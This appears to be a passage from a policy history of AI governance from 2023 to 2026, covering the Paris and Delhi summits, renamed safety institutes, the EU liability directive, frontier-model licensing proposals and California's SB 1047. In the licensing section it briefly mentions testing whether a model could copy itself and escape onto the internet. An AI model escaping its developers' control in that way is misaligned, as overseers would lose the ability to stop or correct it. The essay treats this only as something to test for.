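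The United States did not sign the statement. Vance's speech, which complained of too much regulation, is the closest it came to a public explanation. The British government did not sign either, but it gave a different reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about the harder questions of national security.

The British explanation has some support. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by the consultancy DGA Group, reports that France angered the British by moving safety to side events. But a year later Britain endorsed the Delhi declaration, which has less about danger than the Paris statement and is no clearer about governance. The main difference was that the United States also signed this time. British ministers may have sincerely disliked the Paris text and still have been glad not to oppose Washington.

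Few other countries joined the United States in declining to sign. The published list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union. China signed, and so did Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, which all had close ties with Washington that could have given them a reason to abstain.

### Delhi and the American signature

India's choice of "impact" is harder to assess because Trump was already in office when India took on the next summit, so the dates cannot rule out American influence as they can for France. But India also had its own reasons. It had co-chaired the Paris summit, and its own summit was the first in the Global South. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a deliberate widening of the agenda from frontier risks to economic growth and social inclusion, under the slogan "People, Planet and Progress". India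 had commercial hopes too. Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the boost from the event at $200 billion.

The wording of the declaration suggests American influence more strongly than the theme does. The Delhi text omits "human rights" as well as "inclusive" and "sustainable", the two adjectives in the title of the Paris statement. It adds phrases about "respecting national sovereignty" and voluntary measures by industry, which suited a US government that disliked international rules. These changes make sense if India wanted the United States to sign and removed what had kept it from signing in Paris.

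The Delhi wording also makes sense if its drafters paid no special attention to America. The text had to be acceptable to 87 countries, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, and declarations with so many signatories seldom contain much of substance. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version, so the bargaining over the wording had ended more than a week before the summit. The draft does not record who had asked for what. American influence is more likely on the Delhi wording than on the Paris theme, but this is still an inference from the wording.

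The Indian government still used the word "safety" elsewhere. In the same month, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) that "safety and security remain critical priorities" and that India had a key role in global AI safety efforts. Governments had commissioned this scientific review at Bletchley, but the United States is not on the list of those that nominated expert advisers for the 2026 edition. The foreword appeared in a document that did not need American approval, unlike the one from which India omitted the word. This is some evidence that India omitted it to accommodate the United States, though a minister would find it awkward to avoid "safety" while introducing a safety report.

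The *International AI Safety Report* has narrowed its scope but kept "safety" in its title. The word became more prominent when the title was shortened from the 2024 version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks at the frontier. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, explained that evidence about these risks was the most uncertain and that a new UN scientific panel would cover broader questions. The British institute had made much the same cut, and the report's example suggests that a narrower scope did not require the institute to give up the word "safety".

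Companies also stood by some of the commitments they made in Seoul after the summits stopped seeking new ones. More organizations joined these commitments in February 2025, and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, as Bengio and colleagues report. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

### What executives wrote in the same years

If AI executives had persuaded governments to drop their concern with safety, the executives' own writing should have changed first. Pérez-Urbina's study allows a rough check. It began with nineteen people: the heads and technology chiefs of the leading AI companies and of the chipmaker Nvidia, several investors, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Seven had written enough about AI and society to qualify, and the study took two texts from each, fourteen in total.

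The coding covered both trust in technology and how authors respond to concerns about it. Each text's score is the number of coded sentences per 1,000 words, with the most central claims counted double. For example, a 2,000-word text with six sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress and four that put efficiency first would score (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points. Sentences that admit a risk, or propose a remedy other than more technology, lower the score.

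The score rose for five of the seven authors. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called in 2020 for rules that consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In 2025 he wanted policy that deals with risks "without stymying innovation". The score fell for Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI. In thirteen of the fourteen texts, the author acknowledged some risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical solution. In the other, his manifesto, Andreessen acknowledged no risk.

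Much of this shift happened before Paris, so the order of events is compatible with industry influence. But Pichai's second text was about the Paris summit, and France had chosen the summit's theme long before he wrote it. Pérez-Urbina accepts that a higher score in the second text does not prove a change of mind, because an author may be writing for a different audience. The study excluded speeches, interviews and short posts, which leaves out Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind entirely. It also does not try to measure whether anyone was persuaded.

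Eighteen of the nineteen people in Pérez-Urbina's study did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and many of them soon began to dismiss such worries openly. The study's most useful suggestion is that the prominence of safety at the time may itself have provoked this reaction, which fits Meyer and Staggenborg's account of how countermovements form. The study is less convincing where it says that the Trump administration's approach won international support in Paris, because nearly sixty countries signed a statement that the administration rejected.

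### The network and the institutes

The institutes' international network also began in Seoul, where ten governments and the EU agreed to set it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The ministers planned technical cooperation in which their institutes would share good practice and the data they used in evaluations, and develop common guidelines for safety testing.

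In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the planned work accurately, and the old one was out of date because the British and American institutes no longer had "safety" in their names. The institutes from Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore still did, and none of them needed the network to drop the word. The change mainly helped the British and the Americans, especially the Americans, whose commerce secretary had instructed their institute to oppose foreign regulation. The most plausible motive is a wish to keep the United States in the network, but the new name is weak evidence of this because the members could have chosen it for its accuracy.

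Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and India all founded national institutes with "Safety" in their names between early 2024 and early 2025. None of them had dropped the word by the end of 2025, though Britain and the United States had. Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain's change.

South Korea is the most informative of these countries because its government changed. President Yoon Suk-yeol had promoted the plan for a Korean institute at the Seoul summit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. He was out of office by April 2025, and the opposition won the election that June. The new government kept the institute's name. A transfer of power is therefore not enough to explain the American renaming, because the incoming government also has to object to what the name stands for.

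Canada kept its AI safety institute's name even though its policy changed. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in 2025, said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economy. Peter Kyle had made much the same case in Britain, but a government can evidently shift its focus to growth without renaming its institute. That slightly strengthens the view that Kyle had an American audience in mind, although Canada was then in a trade dispute with Trump and had less reason than Britain to make friendly gestures.

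All six countries trade with the United States, and most depend on it for their defence. If Washington had demanded that its partners drop the word "safety", some of them would probably have complied. It seems more likely that Britain dropped it as a gesture, without a general American demand. None of the six is known to have had a domestic campaign against AI safety on the scale of the American super PAC Leading the Future, so their experience does not show how an institute that kept its name would fare against one.

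### The liability directive

The European Commission faced the same suspicion as the British government. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to prove their case in court. On 11 February, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission published its 2025 work programme, which listed the directive for withdrawal.

The coincidence is striking but proves little, because the Commission would have needed more than a morning to write its work programme. It said it acted because it foresaw no agreement on the directive, and it denied that American pressure had played a part, though it would have denied this in any case. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's survey of that month's changes, mentions that the US government had complained about "excessive" European regulation of AI.

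The Commission probably did not plan to withdraw the directive to win goodwill in Washington. The first bans under the EU's AI Act took effect that same month, on 2 February, and two days later the Commission published guidelines that interpreted several of them broadly. The Act was a much larger target for American critics than the directive, which was still only a proposal. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also described the withdrawal list as an "invitation" to legislators to say if they wanted to keep the text, according to Osborne Clarke. The Commission did not formally withdraw the directive until October, which left eight months in which it could have changed its mind.

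The Commission was then cutting rules to make Europe more competitive, and a proposal with little prospect of agreement was easy to drop. That is enough to explain the decision without American pressure, though officials no doubt knew that the US government would not mind. Unlike renaming the institutes, dropping the directive had real legal consequences, because people with a claim against an AI company lost the prospect of rules that would have made their claims easier to prove across the EU.

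## Licensing: who proposed it, who dropped it and why

The European Commission withdrew a liability directive, while in the United States, licensing for frontier models never got beyond proposals. On 16 May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham noted that nobody can simply build a nuclear power plant, and asked Sam Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman answered, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that a system of prior approval would be disastrous.

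### Five proposals

Microsoft endorsed Altman's call a week after the hearing, in a blueprint called *Governing AI*. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, came out in July. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a short framework for a law, which the AI policy database AGORA reproduces as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, went furthest by writing a complete draft law for Congress, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which it published in April 2024 as *Model Legislation* (2024).

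| Proposal | What would need permission | Threshold | Who would give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Any effort above the threshold, with tests before release | "A certain scale of capabilities", beyond the models of 2023 | A new agency |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Developing or deploying highly capable models, and running the data centres behind them | Computing power at first, capabilities later | A new regulator |
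| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Wide deployment, and possibly development | Risk of severe harm to the public, with no figure | Left open |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Developing advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses | No figure, but GPT-4 and facial recognition as examples | An independent oversight body |
| CAIP, April 2024 | Hardware, training, possession of a model's weights, and deployment | Dangerous or near-frontier capabilities | A new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration |

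Altman wanted licences only for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, which he admitted might take a long time to arrive. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast, he replied that it was "not for what these models are capable of today". The agency would test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check the results. Anderljung and colleagues also thought the models of 2023 did not need licences. Blumenthal and Hawley named GPT-4, which was already on sale, among the models to be licensed, so they were asking for more than the industry had offered.

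Microsoft's plan is the most detailed on enforcement. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the risks and let outside experts test the model. The developer would also have to use a licensed data centre, whose operator would in some cases check who its customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Microsoft runs such data centres, including the one in Iowa where OpenAI trained GPT-4, and would have had little trouble getting a licence, but it said other companies could qualify, even with their own infrastructure. That September Microsoft backed the senators' licensing scheme, which its *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) calls "a sensible balance".

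The CAIP bill was the only one of the five that legislators could have introduced as it stood. *RTFB* (thezvi, 2024), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through it clause by clause. Anyone training a model with at least 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would have to register the plan, test the model monthly and stop if it scored 80 per cent on any of several benchmarks. Models with dangerous capabilities, or close to the frontier, would need four permits, and new ones after any substantial change. Three randomly chosen officials would decide each application within 60 days. Makers of specialized systems, such as weather-forecasting models, could fill in a form of less than two pages.

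A developer who went ahead with training after being refused permission could face 10 to 25 years in prison. In an emergency, the president could seize a model's weights or order a general halt.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the CAIP bill would have started monitoring at a twentieth of that amount. By then the usual threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶, a hundred times CAIP's. The bill exempted existing systems, but even Mowshowitz, who liked most of it, thought its threshold was too low.

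### The objections and the replies

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published an early and influential case against licensing on 10 June 2023, less than four weeks after Altman's testimony. In their AI as Normal Technology article *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued first that no government could enforce it. They said malicious developers would ignore the rule, and falling costs would soon put powerful models within reach of too many people to police. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper.

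Their other example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which its developers had trained on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At Amazon's prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, this would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Bulk buyers pay less, so Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost at less than $1 million. They conceded that a licence for models above a high threshold might be easier to enforce, but said it would gain a few years at most.

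Belfield's figures support the opposite conclusion. GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and he thought another such jump was possible by 2030. Only five to ten companies could then afford to train a frontier model, and they would need data centres too large to hide. Both conclusions can hold because the newest model keeps getting more expensive while last year's gets cheaper to copy. A licence can therefore control who builds a dangerous model first, but it cannot keep everyone else from building one eventually. Whether the delay justifies licensing depends on how governments and defenders use it.

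Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licences would entrench the largest companies. If thousands of applications relied on the same few models, one security flaw would affect them all, and a handful of companies would decide what chatbots may say. They saw the lobbying for licences as an attempt by the industry to gain control of its regulator, known as regulatory capture, and Altman's enthusiasm for licences made this easy to believe.

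The proposals included some protections against regulatory capture. The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers and waiting periods before regulators could join the companies they had supervised. CAIP would have barred anyone who had worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years from the agency's senior posts. Belfield argued that a high compute threshold exempts small companies, and that compliance would cost the big ones a small fraction of their development spending.

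These are decent answers on burden but less convincing on favouritism, because CAIP's officials would have scored applicants partly on their "reputation". Mowshowitz worried that the agency could use this criterion to shut out newcomers or anyone the government disliked.

The arguments that a licensing rule would be hard to enforce and that it would protect OpenAI from competition also partly undercut each other, because a rule that developers could easily evade would give OpenAI little protection. Both arguments hold only if honest small developers obey the rule and dangerous ones don't, which is possible but needs more support than Kapoor and Narayanan gave it.

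Licensing conflicted with open models in a way that no drafting could remove. Under Microsoft's plan, a powerful model would run in a licensed data centre, so people could not download it. Under CAIP's bill, officials would have judged whether a developer could trace a model's use, prevent risky modifications and shut it down, none of which is possible once the weights are public. The bill did require them to weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic decisions. Mowshowitz thought this clause made no sense, since any model dangerous enough to need a permit would fail most of the criteria.

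Some supporters considered this a reason for licensing. Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, told the Senate that the most capable models should not be "freely shared around the world". Kapoor and Narayanan replied that security experts have learned to deal with flaws openly rather than rely on secrecy. That lesson comes from software that its makers can repair after release, and a published model is harder to repair.

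The last major objection was that nobody knew how to measure the risk. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examined the popular comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines. They found that it fits badly in several respects, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. A pill has a fixed composition, while users can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools. The harms also can't be given reliable probabilities. Stanford HAI pointed out that even "dangerous capabilities" has no self-evident or value-neutral definition.

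Supporters admitted much of this. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage, and Microsoft called computing power an imperfect measure that was unlikely to last. Belfield therefore proposed that developers first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and only later need approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) tried to work out a full approval scheme. The measurement problem was probably the best reason to delay licensing in 2023, but it is a much weaker reason to give up on licensing for good, because better tests would solve part of the problem.

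Critics also objected on legal grounds. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the CAIP bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would censor speech before publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) is less categorical. It concludes that the First Amendment may give models some protection but does not rule out regulation, and that a licensing law would also have to satisfy administrative law and due process.

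Duffield and Marc Andreessen opposed this kind of control altogether, but most of the other critics wanted different rules. On 26 June 2023, about two weeks after attacking licensing, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI companies must publish transparency reports. Christina Montgomery of IBM told Graham that the country did not need a new agency, but she favoured rules for high-risk uses of AI, as in Europe, and accepted that some tools might need a licence. Brookings published an argument that licences would not be enough, especially if they covered only the largest models.

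The countermovement could therefore draw on an existing case against licensing. Researchers with no objection to regulation had made it by the summer of 2023, two years before Leading the Future launched.

### How the support ended

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but the year ended without one. In September 2025, he and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would forbid developers to release an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, a requirement close to a licence.

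Altman changed his position much more. On 8 May 2025 he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee with executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. When Senator Ted Cruz asked what a European-style system of prior approval would do to America's position in the AI race, Altman said it would be disastrous. Fortune (2025) described this testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony and quoted his advice to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long".

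The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because Cruz had described a heavy system and Altman may still have been willing to accept a narrow licence for extreme capabilities. But in 2023 Altman had wanted licences for more powerful future systems, and by 2025 those systems were two years closer, so by his original reasoning the need for licences had grown.

His request had also done him little harm. Fortune (2023) reported "no immediate sign" at the time that Congress would write sweeping rules, and the testimony earned him goodwill. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs" (Understanding AI, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*). Altman may have meant what he said in 2023 and changed his mind as competition with China and the politics of Washington changed, or he may have supported a rule that he never expected to have to obey.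 His public statements are consistent with both explanations.

By August 2025, when OpenAI's president backed Leading the Future, the company's leaders had joined the opponents of licensing. Peter Kyle probably settled for less than he wanted in Britain, but OpenAI did not do so under either account.

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo are a better example of people settling for less. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, and he thought AI far more capable than people might arrive soon, with a serious risk of catastrophe. Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, doubted such forecasts and had opposed California's SB 1047. In October 2024 they published a joint proposal in *Time*. Under it, developers would disclose when a model reached certain capabilities, even before release. They would also publish the goals and rules they train their models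 to follow, and their reasons for believing a model safe. The law would protect employees who report dangers.

Kokotajlo and Ball could agree on transparency without agreeing about the risk. If Kokotajlo was right, the disclosures would reveal the danger in time for stronger action, and if Ball was right, they would show that no such action was necessary. Officials also would not have to decide how much risk is too much. Kokotajlo asked for much less than his fears seemed to justify, while Ball accepted new legal duties for AI companies, which many on his side rejected. Ball later advised the Trump White House on AI policy.

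Advocates already wanted transparency before licensing failed. Blumenthal and Hawley, like Anderljung and colleagues, had wanted it alongside licences. As support for licensing faded, the disclosure rules were the part of these packages that people with opposite views of AI could still support.

### Advocates and their money

Ministers and cabinet secretaries imposed the safety institutes' new names. Advocacy groups and their funders choose their own demands, so their behaviour is a better test of whether people dropped licensing to placate opponents.

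In April 2025, CAIP published a second bill, the Responsible AI Act. Independent auditors would certify a developer's safeguards, and a new federal office would review the audits and could demand more before issuing a deployment permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025). This was still licensing, though it sounds milder than the four permits of the year before. CAIP then ran out of money and closed within months.

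Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, blamed the movement's priorities in a series of essays that spring and summer. He estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. In his view, the main problem was that AI companies had bad incentives, which only binding laws could change. He argued that good ideas for such laws went unused because nobody was paid to turn them into bills and take them to Congress. He thought funders knew too little about politics to see this.

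Some evidence supports him. *Certified Safe* observed in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman's testimony, that nobody had yet both published a comprehensive scheme for approving frontier models and assessed whether it would work. CAIP's bill had been public for four months by then, but it left most of the permit criteria to the future agency.

One reply was that CAIP's bills had weaknesses regardless of the merits of licensing. Critics of the later bill disliked its precise definition of a frontier model, which in places used the figure of 10²⁶ operations. Congress usually leaves such details to an agency because it seldom updates outdated laws. Mowshowitz had made the opposite complaint about the first bill, that it left too much to the agency's discretion. A funder could reasonably have wanted strong legislation and still decided not to fund CAIP.

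A second reply is that strong bills do badly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the heaviest approaches "have failed to gain traction", while more moderate ones have become law. Green-Lowe could answer that the strong bills failed because hardly anyone funded campaigns for them. The record doesn't show whether that is right, because nobody ran a well-funded campaign for federal licensing. American tax law also gives funders a reason for caution, since private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying. Much of their money therefore goes to research, whatever they think about licensing.

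It is therefore unclear whether funders were accommodating anyone. No large funder is known to have said that it avoided licensing so as not to provoke the industry, and doubts about the bills, the group and the law would have led to the same decisions. If fear of a backlash did play a part, Green-Lowe's experience suggests that it led funders to withhold grants, and those decisions leave very little evidence.

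Other advocates asked for more over the same period. The Future of Life Institute, commenting on the Senate's plans for AI, wanted a central federal authority and auditors who could prohibit a model's release. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked mainly on technical safety research, turned towards policy from mid-2023. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two of its researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), went far beyond an American licence. They favoured an international "Off Switch", meaning the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, followed at some point by a worldwide halt. They judged light regulation, with companies still racing each other, extremely unsafe.

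The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 took a similar demand to the public. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments would not lift without broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. A prohibition is stricter than a licence, but signing the statement was easier than writing a bill, and it contained no threshold, agency or penalties for anyone to object to.

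The movement split between members who settled for transparency and members who demanded a ban, which left few people to argue for licensing, the middle position that Altman, Microsoft and two senators had shared in 2023. The timing suggests that advances in AI, and the failure to regulate it, were making those demanding a ban more alarmed. If advocates had been trying mainly to calm their opponents, that group should have been shrinking.

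### Was there ever enough support to lose?

Licensing looked popular in 2023. Besides Blumenthal, Hawley and Graham, Senators Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, told a House committee that the country might need a new body "to license AI software". Anderljung and colleagues cite two American polls on approval before release. Support was 52 per cent in January 2022 and 70 per cent in an April survey.

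Much of this support was conditional or vague. Altman and Anderljung's group wanted licences for future models. Several senators liked the idea of an agency but didn't say what it should refuse to license. At the same hearing, Senator John Kennedy warned that Congress might harm a technology it did not understand. Pollsters asked about the principle before anyone had estimated its cost or run advertisements against it. Nobody turned the senators' framework into a bill while interest was highest.

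Congress had never adopted licensing, so it did not retreat from it. OpenAI did retreat, because it gave up a demand that its chief executive had made under his own name and called his first priority. Those in the safety movement who had wanted licences and now campaigned for disclosure had given up part of their demand, even if they hoped to return to it. Narayanan and Kapoor had preferred disclosure from the start, so they had given up nothing.

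The critics' concerns stayed in the debate after licensing had faded. S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill on extreme AI risks, states that new requirements should "not bar new entrants". In 2026 some of the companies returned to the subject. OpenAI published a framework, and eight days later Anthropic proposed government testing modelled on aviation safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI's framework works out the preemption of state laws far more fully than the methods for measuring risk.

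## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to the transparency law SB 53

Congress never voted on licensing, but in August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their precautions and report serious incidents. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

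### What SB 1047 required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help write and promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account is from the supporters' side, credits Economic Security California Action with the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

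The early version of the bill centred on requiring developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could rule out any "hazardous capability" in it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), which analysed the March text. Such capabilities included helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. Developers who could rule them out would certify this under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. They could not train or release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would issue standards and review the certificates.

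The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. No existing model was that large. Before training one, a developer had to have cybersecurity, a safety protocol and the means to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it had to test the model and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, $500 million of damage or comparably grave harm. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

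SB 1047 would have let the state attorney general sue for damages or ask a court to stop a developer before any harm occurred. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for repeated violations, or $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model covered. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that American law already expects companies to take reasonable care that their products do not hurt people. In their view, the bill mainly clarified what this meant for AI and let the state act against a company that refused to test.

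None of this was licensing, because a developer judged for itself whether its model was safe enough, and the state had to go to court if it disagreed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) made the same point in June, but the committee's own amendments brought the bill closer to licensing than any other version. They would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill kept the audits and started them two years earlier, but it let developers release a model whatever the auditor found.

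### Who asked for the amendments

The main changes between March and August 2024 weakened the bill in different ways.

| Change | Who had asked or complained | What the bill lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only models that cost over $100 million to train count, and a clause on models with similar performance goes | Industry associations, which called the performance clause unclear | Cheaper models that perform as well |
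| Shutdown applies only to copies the developer controls | Open-source developers and the California Chamber of Commerce | A duty that might have reached copies in other companies' data centres |
| No Frontier Model Division | Anthropic, and others who feared bureaucracy | A specialized regulator |
| Fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic, and others who feared premature enforcement | Fines for carelessness that had not yet endangered anyone |
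| "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | Anthropic, which thought the old standard too prescriptive | A stricter but less familiar standard |
| No penalty of perjury | Anthropic and the industry associations | Any new criminal liability for false statements |
| Fine-tuning that costs under $10 million creates no duties | Open-source developers and Anthropic | Duties for people who cheaply modify a large model |
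| No rule on uniform prices for computing power and models | Startups, larger companies and Anthropic | A competition measure that one sponsor wanted |

The exemption for cheap fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) was the hardest to defend on safety grounds. The Assembly committee had noted in June that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. A leaked estimate put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. But the exemption spared hobbyists and startups duties that few of them could have met, and the original developer still had to consider what others might do to its model.

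Some amendments made the bill stronger. The Assembly committee removed the exemption for developers who certified their own models as harmless, partly because the Chamber of Commerce had complained that nobody can test a model before it exists. After that change, developers of every large model had duties under the bill. In August the sponsors also agreed to make developers publish their protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, instead of only sending them to the state.

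The bill's sponsors said openly that they were responding to objections. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained each August change, usually by naming a complaint that it answered. Wiener said in a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) that he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders" and made adjustments "to accommodate diverse needs". Advocates seldom admit to accommodation so plainly, which makes the August 2024 amendments the clearest example of it in this period.

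Many of the changes came from Anthropic (2024), which had sent the Assembly a list of amendments in July and offered to support the bill if they were adopted. It wanted developers to publish safety plans but decide for themselves what to put in them. Under its proposal, the state would act before any harm only against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer with an inadequate plan would share liability. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The company still disliked the audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the attorney general's power to seek court orders in advance.

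Lobbying for a different version of the bill did not make Anthropic part of the countermovement. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which did belong to it, told Wiener that month that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead. Nothing suggests that the August amendments changed the firm's position. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, Democrats on the U.S. House Science Committee (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

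### The campaign

In April, the Senate committee listed nine organizations opposed to the bill. By June, the Assembly committee listed nineteen, which now included insurance, fuel and small-business groups as well as technology associations. Thirty-nine organizations supported the bill in June, including the state council of the service workers' union SEIU, many AI safety groups and a few startups.

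The legislature was more favourable to the bill than these lists suggest. The Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1. In late August the Assembly passed the amended version by 49 to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave its final approval by 29 to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Opposition in the Senate grew even though the amendments had weakened the bill, probably because the campaign against it had reached more members.

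Astral Codex Ten reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk and his company xAI supported it. This counts against the theory that the largest companies wanted the bill to shut out competitors. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor in its favour. Nancy Pelosi, the former US House speaker, opposed it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited two other California Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, in its letter asking for a veto. The opposition therefore included Democrats as well as Republicans and libertarians, so a Democratic governor could side with it and still have allies in his own party.

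Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 each had a poll. Opponents first published one whose question described the bill in loaded terms. People from both sides then agreed on neutral wording for another poll, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25, though most respondents had probably never heard of it.

### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill worked. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. It applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He also thought the bill lacked an empirical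 analysis of where AI was heading.

An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce used Newsom's argument about small models before he did, writing in April that smaller models "can present much greater risks" than large ones. In June it complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications, which became Newsom's second point. In the spring it had also wanted the state to let the US AI Safety Institute finish its work first, and Newsom cited the institute's forthcoming guidance. Astral Codex Ten doubts that "a single person in the world" believed the argument about small models, and it is partly right, because the coalition was not asking for strict rules on such models.

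Newsom repeated only some of the opponents' arguments. He rejected the views, held by some of them, that the dangers were imaginary or that only the federal government should deal with them. He did not mention open-source models, although they had dominated much of the public argument.

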